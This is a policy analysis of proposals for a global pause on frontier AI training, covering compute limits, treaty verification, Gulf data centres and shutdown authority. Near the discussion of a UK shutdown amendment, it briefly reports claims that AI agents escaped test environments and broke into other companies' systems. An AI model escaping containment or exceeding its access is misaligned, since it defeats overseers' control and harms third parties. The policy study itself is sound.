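Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. They don't assume that the technology, institutions or political will exist yet, and they say some of the hardware changes are not ready for use. They want governments and companies to start building the system now because they fear the opportunity may close within a few years.

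They also argue that tests of a model's abilities are a poor trigger for a pause, because a test can miss a danger nobody has thought of. But they say officials could use tests to keep the compute limit up to date. If a new model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, an expert panel can lower the limit.

Some people want this kind of preparation without calling for a pause. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so as to create an option for later. It also urges Congress to make sure that companies can build data centers in America.

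### How low to set the limit

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a specific amount of compute. Two are the plans above, and the others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below assumes a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half its theoretical speed.

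| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licensing above | Ban compared with Grok 4's training run | Time for the hidden site to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1/500 | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 1/50 | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Twice as large | 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Twice as large | 3 years |

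The strictest ban sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. A low limit leaves a wide margin of safety below today's frontier, but a site small enough to escape notice could exceed it in about a day. A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to enforce against hidden sites, but based on figures for known training runs, it would let developers train models somewhat larger than Grok 4.

The two looser proposals also limit how fast a group of chips may calculate, which makes them stricter than their limits on training runs suggest. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 5,000 H100-equivalents. At that speed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so the limit on speed would usually matter more than the limit on the run. Aguirre's maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is just over a thirtieth of Colossus 2's capacity, would allow such a run in under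 four months.

### The case against a treaty

Sceptics doubt, first, that governments would accept the losses from a pause. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would restrict something that people also use for programming, drug discovery and robotics, and the economic harm would grow as more of the economy came to depend on it. Countries also have little reason to make nuclear weapons more powerful once they can destroy an enemy's cities and bases, whereas AI has no comparable point beyond which more intelligence stops being useful. Most people, according to the essay, don't expect superintelligence soon, if ever.

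The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nonproliferation treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a treaty would not restrain AI either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and that North Korea left it. They credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but think even one failure of a superintelligence treaty would be too many. Their draft is strict for this reason, which a sceptic would also take as grounds for expecting it to fail.

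Another objection comes from game theory. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, also on LessWrong, argues that a pause needs four conditions, none of which holds. The game must continue indefinitely, the parties must be able to verify compliance, pausing must be rational for each of them, and uncertainty must favor caution. The essay's argument about the first condition starts from a standard result about repeated games. Rivals can cooperate if each has more to lose from the end of cooperation than it can gain by cheating once. In a simple version, a country receives R in each period of a shared pause, T in the period when it cheats, and P in each period after the pause has collapsed. If it values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, it keeps to the pause when

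R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

The last term is the punishment, the low payoffs that follow once nobody trusts the cheater. But the race to superintelligence may end permanently when somebody wins, and in that case the punishment never comes. A country that expects to win by cheating then compares R/(1 − δ) with W, the value of winning, and cheats if W is larger.

The argument depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If superintelligence kills everyone, including those who build it, W is terrible and nobody who believes this wants to win. MIRI's researchers rely on governments coming to believe it. But the essay calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy" however dangerous superintelligence may be, meaning that another strategy does at least as well whatever the rival does. This claim is most plausible where a country expects its rival to cheat without being caught, because the country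 would then face the danger whether or not it paused. Verification therefore matters even to governments that are fully convinced of the danger.

Some sceptics think that knowledge of AI has spread too widely for anyone to command a halt. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes how the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its strongest systems in June 2026. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

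Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects to the goal itself. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Ball asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of his argument, the ban would require an officially approved place to build superintelligence, run by a global body, so a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, would end up creating the technology the statement was meant to prohibit.

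*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ball also argued that any version of the ban specific enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz thinks it would be insane to build superintelligence under intense competition and with today's understanding. The physicist Max Tegmark argued for the ban against Ball in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025).

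MIRI's draft partly accepts Ball's premise. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Before that project started, they would also want researchers to have had years of success in solving problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of their disagreement with Ball is about whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems to make the project safe.

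### Two alternatives to a treaty

If a treaty is out of reach, governments could instead try to influence who leads in AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, proposes that the United States and other democracies build most of the world's AI infrastructure together. The report does not discuss a pause, but its reasoning about where to put data centers depends on the power that states have over the data centers they host, which a treaty would also use.

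Phillips-Robins and colleagues think catastrophe is more likely if authoritarian governments lead the race, because those governments are more likely to hide failures and suppress warnings, which they compare to Chernobyl. They add that a close race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead would relieve that pressure. They say they want to shift the balance of progress toward democracies without speeding up construction overall. The coalition they propose would be a loose network of countries that cooperate on supply chains and safety research and use common standards for reporting incidents.

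Scher argues in response to such plans that a lead of months is too short to solve alignment, whoever holds it. The coalition and treaty proposals also differ on where compute should be located. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want data centers spread across allied countries so that no single failure or attack does too much damage. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated at fewer sites, partly because other states could then disable them more easily.

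The other alternative is to threaten sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would see this as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centers. They expected each state to hold back because it knew this. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its appeal is that rivals need not trust each other, sign an agreement or let inspectors in.

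In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the attacks as a reason not to put too much compute in the Gulf.

The threat deters only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and can reach it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even under their own plan, a country with a large stock of chips could break out quickly and leave others little time to react. Deterrence without inspections would give them even less warning. Deterrence could also start the war it is meant to prevent, since a country whose data center has been blown up may not accept that the attack was purely defensive. To reduce that danger, MIRI's draft would require the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. AI Frontiers, which credits Hendrycks with the idea for Whole-Lab Inspection, keeps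 sabotage as a fallback but warns that retaliation during a race could grow into a wider conflict.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Will the largest data centers stay in a few countries? Two governments could reach most of today's AI compute. If cheap power or lighter rules moved the frontier elsewhere, a pause would need the consent of more host states.
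2. Who can order a data center to stop? The treaty plans assume that governments have this power over private companies or can quickly obtain it, including where the owner, the operator and the developer are in different countries.
3. Can inspectors find undeclared chips? AI Frontiers expects sales records, satellites and electricity data to reveal any large project. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this would work for small ones.
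4. Can inspectors tell what declared chips are doing? If they can't, they must either switch off a great deal of useful computing or accept some risk of cheating.
5. How long would a limit keep working? The faster the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the sooner the loosest limits become useless and the strictest become impossible to enforce.
6. Would the United States, China and other states join, and would they stay? That depends on how their leaders judge the danger, the value of winning and the chance that a rival is cheating.

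## Whether cheap power and light regulation are moving training abroad

The United States hosts nearly three quarters of the world's AI chips, but some analysts expect the next large sites to go to countries with cheaper power and fewer rules. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that slow permits and crowded power grids are increasing the pressure to build abroad, and that the Gulf states are becoming indispensable to the growth of AI. A pause would then need the consent of more governments, including some whose economic plans depend on data centers. So far, the shift consists mostly of proposed sites and sites under construction. Long waits for a grid connection are a stronger reason to leave than cheap power abroad.

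### Signs of a shift

The clearest numbers come from *Giant data centers* (2026) by the research firm Uptime Intelligence, which tracks proposals for sites of more than 100 MW. North America's share of newly proposed data center power fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026. The share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent as companies announced more gigawatt campuses there. That leaves 15 percent for the rest of the world, mainly Asia and Latin America, up from 6 percent, a larger gain than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

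North America still had nearly two thirds of the proposed power, and a few gigawatt campuses can shift a region's share for a half-year by several percentage points. Many proposed data centers are also never built. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two thirds of their data centers' requests for grid power once they have to pay for them. The figures also cover all very large data centers, whether or not they will hold AI chips.

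Public opposition gives companies a reason to consider building elsewhere. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. A later survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, found that local opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Nearly 70 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans were opposed, so neither party can easily ignore the issue.

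Counties have imposed moratoriums on data center construction, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some governors want to tax the energy that data centers use. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on the largest data centers. The state has not decided whether the order covers a 500 MW project near Tonawanda Seneca land, according to a Guardian report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. The tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting that project in court. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect.

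Grid equipment is also in short supply. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centers worldwide. American utilities imported 71 percent of their large power transformers in 2023, and AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment may lengthen delays in getting it.

None of this has stopped American construction. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with the 96 sites then in Epoch AI's database, though the AIAIAI.FYI list is surely incomplete. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reported the same month that opposition was surging but that many far larger facilities were still on the way. One of them, OpenAI's site in New Mexico, is already under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects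 that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, about three and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now. A company blocked from building in New York can also try Texas or New Mexico before looking abroad to places such as Abu Dhabi.

### What cheap power is worth, and what a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to data center companies. It follows an imaginary 100 MW site, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, for twelve years in each of ten countries. The researchers add up what the owner would earn and spend, including taxes, and discount later years by 6 percent a year because investors value money less the longer they wait for it. They then add an estimate of what the site would be worth at the end. In the United States the total comes to about $10 billion. Changing one condition at a time shows how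 much each matters:

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It starts one year later | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| It starts six months later | $353 million |
| It loses typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Electricity costs half as much again | $221 million |
| Servers from Taiwan face a 20 percent tariff, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
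| A hot climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

Most of the cost of delay follows from the discounting. If a project is worth V when it starts now, the same project starting a year later is worth V/1.06. The loss is

V − V/1.06 ≈ 0.057 V,

or about $570 million on a $10 billion site, close to the model's figure. The true cost may well be higher for a company that develops its own models, since it would also spend that year with less compute than its rivals.

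Electricity matters less because it is a small part of the budget. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW of constant use costs about $66 million a year. When the site first reaches full capacity, it earns nearly $200 million a month. Computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, makes up 70 to 80 percent of the investment. In the model, losses rise in proportion to the power price, so even free electricity would add only about $441 million to the site's value, less than a year's delay would subtract.

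This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that companies leave because power costs less abroad. They go where they can get power soon. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that any site with power for chips will find customers, "whatever the power costs".

Time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, therefore matters most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments, and in Northern Virginia the wait for a grid connection can last seven years.

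Many American developers avoid that wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. The 24-month estimate is an average of 18 months for sites that start with on-site power and 30 for sites that wait for the grid. But on-site power costs more and is hard to scale up to several gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's.

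The UAE comes first in the resulting ranking and the United States second, with a UAE site worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. Another year of delay for American projects would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition could therefore push data centers abroad if it added a year to the typical project. If American projects were finished nine months sooner, the United States would rank first.

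The general finding about delay is more reliable than the ranking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their timeline for the United States, but only moderate to low confidence in the others. Their estimate for grid-connected sites in India rests mainly on two projects. Even the American estimate depends on their judgment that future projects will be slower. The American projects they examined took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power, and they raised both numbers. Without that increase, the overall average would be 19 months, less than their estimate for the UAE.

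The model also assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country. A 5 percent increase in revenue would raise its value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the advantage of moving from the United States to the UAE. So a company might choose the country with the best customers over the one with the fastest permits. The ten countries do not include Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Sweden or China, and the main ranking does not account for the war in the Gulf. The modeled site is 100 MW, less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar results at a gigawatt because most costs grow with the amount of computing equipment, but a gigawatt of power is harder to find quickly than 100 MW.

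### What the Gulf states have built

The largest overseas project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus with a 1 GW first phase. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

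Builders finished the first two buildings at the UAE-US AI campus in early December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings will provide the first 200 MW. Engineers have begun preparing them for service, and contractors are getting ready for the next phase. After nineteen months, 4 percent of the planned campus has been built, and none of it is in service. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running more than 200 MW of chips a year earlier.

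The full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Two smaller projects are also planned in the country. G42's data center company is about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, as Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*. In Al-Ain, a company called Centix Global AI has only signed a framework agreement for a 200 MW campus, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

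Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain, an AI company backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. The country as a whole aims for 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026). If those targets are realistic, much of Humain's planned capacity will not be built until the 2030s. The data centers planned for 2030 may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of power generation.

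Two other Saudi projects are closer to having a definite site. xAI announced a 500 MW data center, which Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* described as still under construction in spring 2026. DataVolt is developing a $1 billion data center at NEOM, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, to sell compute abroad. In September, the company was trying to shorten the construction time, according to Martin (2026), *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*.

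### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks also cut the buildings' power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

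In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its location. People familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

The price of insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive construction materials, and made it harder to attract engineers.

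Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model to explore what this might do to the UAE's lead:

- In a short war, a six-month delay, 10 percent higher costs for everything except computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment would put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States.
- In a long war, a one-year delay, 20 percent higher costs and a premium of 1 percent would put it 7.8 percent behind, in sixth place.

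Even the second, long-war scenario may be too mild. At the quoted price, a company that could insure an entire site would pay 5 percent of the site's value, five times the premium that scenario assumes.

The UAE is changing the design of its campus rather than abandoning it. Six people familiar with the plans spoke to Reuters for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which appeared in The Straits Times. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 said work was going as planned and that it continually reviews the details. According to Brookings' paper, such defenses are expensive and may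 fail against long campaigns with cheap drones.

In April, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) argued that the region would keep its appeal. The December progress in Abu Dhabi partly supports this view, since construction continued through a war in which Iran threatened the site by name.

The redesign would make a pause harder to verify. Foreign inspectors or satellites could watch one large campus in the desert fairly easily. Monitoring a dozen smaller sites, some of them underground, would require more inspectors and depend more on the host state's honesty.

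### Malaysia, India and Europe

Outside the Gulf, Malaysia already has DayOne's two large AI sites. New data centers there wait a little under three years for a grid connection, about the same as in California, so connection speed alone does not explain the country's appeal. Some of the demand comes from Chinese companies, and US export controls on chips give them a reason to go abroad that is unrelated to cheap power.

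To attract foreign operators, India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to those that serve customers in other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this more expensive than approving projects faster, and probably less effective. They estimate that a grid-connected site in India takes 39 months to start, and that cutting a year from the country's average timeline would move it from fifth to second in their ranking. The British-based company Colt opened a data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The gigawatt site that its backers announced for 2027 is still only planned.

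Finland has a cool climate, plentiful wind power and officials who process several permits at once, but its transmission lines have bottlenecks. The French developer Mistral put billions into data centers in Sweden and France in early 2026. More recently, American investors proposed a €50 billion site in Croatia, powered by its own solar panels and batteries. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centers combined still appear to hold less compute than Amazon's site in Indiana. The European Union had not yet issued its formal call for proposals for AI "gigafactories" when the Abilene site reached 200 MW.

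### Building permits and rules for AI models

"Light regulation" can mean approving buildings, power lines and gas turbines quickly, or leaving developers free to train whatever they like. Arguments about companies moving abroad often confuse the two. A pause depends on controlling training, so quick permits make it harder only by letting companies build more compute sooner.

Almost all of the evidence concerns permits. Abilene received its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. The Amazon site in Indiana had nearly 500 MW running within eighteen months, partly because officials handled its construction and air-quality permits at the same time. These decisions do not prevent a limit on training, since a state could approve a data center in two weeks and still inspect it from the day it opens.

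In the model, Finland ranks ahead of the United States with delays, even though it applies the European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in force. If developers were choosing sites for weak oversight of AI models, Finland should be unattractive. A developer also could not count on escaping such oversight by moving its chips, because some AI laws apply to the developer wherever it trains.

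The UAE is a harder case, because the government control that speeds up construction would also affect enforcement. The government can direct utilities to connect a data center, so it could also order them to disconnect one. In Abu Dhabi, that order would go to a company controlled by the president's brother. The UAE could comply with a pause quickly if it wanted to, but other countries would have little independent means of checking whether it did.

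### Training or inference

Companies benefit from running inference near their users because people notice when a chatbot answers slowly. No user is waiting on a training run, so developers can place it wherever there is enough power. The Brookings paper therefore treats training as much less tied to location than inference. On that reasoning, training should be among the first kinds of work to go abroad.

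Public statements about the Gulf projects mostly describe inference. Oracle's Larry Ellison said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. But the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* reported in 2025 that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to host the training of powerful models.

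No American frontier developer is publicly known to have trained its leading model in the Gulf, and the sites built for such work are not yet in service. Companies rarely disclose where they train, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence about older sites or about what will happen in 2027. They have security and legal reasons to keep training at home. According to Brookings' paper, an overseas site puts a company's model weights, training data and software within reach of foreign intelligence services, and local law may allow the host government to demand data or change how the site operates. The loss would be greatest for a model that competitors have not yet seen.

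Inference could expand abroad even if frontier training does not. The International Energy Agency reported in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". McKinsey expects inference to use more energy than training from 2027. In 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI considered the trend unclear because higher demand could also lead developers to train larger models.

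An inference site still matters to a pause because its chips can usually train models too. Its current use reflects the owner's plans, which can change much faster than the owner can build another data center.

### Orbit and the sea

A few companies want to build data centers outside national territory. American technology executives have proposed putting them in orbit. China opened an underwater data center near Shanghai in June 2026, and the company Panthalassa raised $250 million for wave-powered floating ones in the Pacific. AGSI judges that neither orbit nor the seabed is likely to supply anything like the capacity AI companies need in the near term.

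Large training runs would be especially hard to move there, because they need enormous numbers of tightly connected chips and constant repairs. The owners also wouldn't entirely escape governments. China can reach the site near Shanghai, and under the Outer Space Treaty the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it. For the next few years, these projects matter far less to a pause than another gigawatt of data center capacity in Texas.

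### How many governments a pause would need

If the UAE and Saudi Arabia built everything they have announced, they would have about 11 GW of capacity, equal to 70 percent of the power available for computing today at all the sites on Epoch's list. American capacity will have grown a great deal by the time they finish, so the two countries would probably remain well behind the United States.

A small share of the world's compute can be enough to break an agreement. If the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi hold as much compute per megawatt as Abilene does, they will amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the world's total. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, these chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in a month. In two months they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the detailed proposals for a ban. A 100 MW site like the one in the Carnegie model would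 reach that limit in about four months.

The number of governments that must agree to a pause therefore depends mainly on how many countries host at least one such site. The United States and China could agree to stop most of the world's AI compute and still need the UAE's agreement, perhaps within months. They could also need the agreement of Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and several European countries before the end of the decade, even if the American share of compute barely fell. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, much smaller sites would count, so the list of countries would already be longer.

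Each new host country also gains bargaining power. The Brookings paper warns that host states could use American dependence on their data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The same governments could ask for payment to join a pause. They would have a strong case, since a country that has just spent tens of billions of dollars on a data center would lose more from a shutdown than a country that never built one.

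## Who can order a data center to stop

Each new host country adds a government whose support a pause needs, but other states usually have some power over the data center too. For example, G42 is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. The chips enter the country on terms set by the United States, and the models they run may well have users in Europe. Each of these connections gives some government leverage over the site, but only some kinds of leverage could stop the chips quickly.

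| Government | Source of its power | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The building stands on its territory | Send police, tell the utility to disconnect the site | Stop the same company's work in other countries |
| Operator's home state | The company is its national | Order headquarters to switch off the site remotely, and punish the company if it refuses | Enter the building |
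| State that controls chip exports | Buyers need its permission | Refuse new chips | Switch off chips it has already let through |
| State with valuable customers | The developer wants to sell there | Ban or fine the developer's products | Stop training, or use by customers elsewhere |

The host state is in the strongest position to stop a data center in an emergency, but it still needs a law that lets officials act in time. Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed in the UK Parliament, is the most detailed public draft of such a law. It would let a minister order a shutdown if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure channel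 and hold regular drills. If an operator seemed likely to disobey, officials could themselves close the premises and turn off the systems.

Review would come after the minister acts, which suits an emergency. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. But the draft covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Its literal wording would leave out a model that only its developer is using, such as one that escapes during testing. ITPro reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

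### American operators abroad

If the host state will not act, the operator's home state may be able to. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often that home state would be the United States. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 projects, including planned ones, worth $360 billion in 123 countries outside the United States. For each project, they looked for the operator, defined as the company that ran the site or provided its cloud service. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute.

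| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but the ones they run are much larger. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy's estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is inside the United States. The share that Washington could claim authority over is then

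0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76,

or about 80 percent if the AI figure replaces the general one.

Synergy counts data centers of all kinds, so Epoch AI's 72 percent is a better starting point for AI chips. If American companies operate 56 percent of the remaining 28 percent, the total is 88 percent. That is probably too high, because about 10 of those 28 points are in China, where American companies operate very little. Counting none of China's share as American-operated lowers the total to 82 percent. Authority over American operators abroad therefore adds perhaps 10 to 16 percentage points to what the United States already has at home. These points matter more than their size suggests, because a single site abroad could be enough to break a pause.

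These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and most of today's largest projects. China discloses little, so the dataset surely undercounts its sites. More than a third of the value has no known operator, partly because planned projects often haven't named one. The American share of the value is 48 percent if local companies run that third, but 75 percent if American companies run as much of it as they do of the rest. The dataset also counts Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power, the same way as Amazon, which usually controls the servers too.

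More than $10 billion of projects in a group of countries that includes India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have no identifiable American or Chinese operator. To stop them, the US government would have to rely on the host governments or on its control over chips. That control may reach further, because every AI project with disclosed chips was using American designs.

### Why a legal claim may not stop the chips

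*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* uses the term "jurisdictional hook" for a legal claim that gives a government a basis for issuing orders. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that US regulators have no jurisdiction overseas. The two statements can be reconciled, because an American court can fine the company that runs a data center in Kuala Lumpur even though an American inspector can't enter the building.

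Suppose the US government ordered an American cloud company to stop a data center abroad and the host government ordered it to keep running. The company's executives and bank accounts are in the United States, while the guards, technicians and power supply are in the host country. If the company controls its servers from headquarters, it could probably obey the US order before anyone at the site could prevent it. The host government could then seize the building, but it would need passwords, software and skilled staff to restart the chips. If local staff control the servers, the host government has the advantage.

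Governments have already disputed who controls data stored abroad. The US Cloud Act of 2018 required companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer information in criminal cases even when they stored it in other countries. China has similar laws. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the UAE and other countries saw these laws as an erosion of their sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims over foreign data centers with the host countries, as it did over data.

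Many European customers believe an American cutoff is a real possibility. In a survey by the Swiss company Proton, 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services, ITPro reported. Proton sells alternatives to American services, so it has an interest in that result. The fear is still reasonable, because a company that can lock out a customer can obey an order to do so.

A shutdown order is harder to target when several companies share a data center. In this arrangement, called colocation, companies rent racks in the same building and share its power and cooling. According to Shah and Feldman, colocation accounts for about a fifth of global computing capacity, and landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Cutting power to such a building could shut down a bank's or hospital's systems along with the dangerous AI model, so officials would have good reason to hesitate.

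### What Washington can demand in the Gulf

The United States has attached more conditions to its chips in the Gulf than anywhere else. Under the agreement of May 2025, the UAE may import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that G42 would get a fifth and that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country. The U.S. Department of Commerce said at the campus's unveiling that compute there is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, whose customers must pass identity checks.

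G42's fifth, 100,000 chips a year, would still add about as much compute annually as the campus's first two buildings may hold, if every chip matched Nvidia's B300. So far G42 has received approval for far fewer. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, and the Middle East Institute has urged it to, so outsiders can't tell whether either company promised to stop its chips on request.

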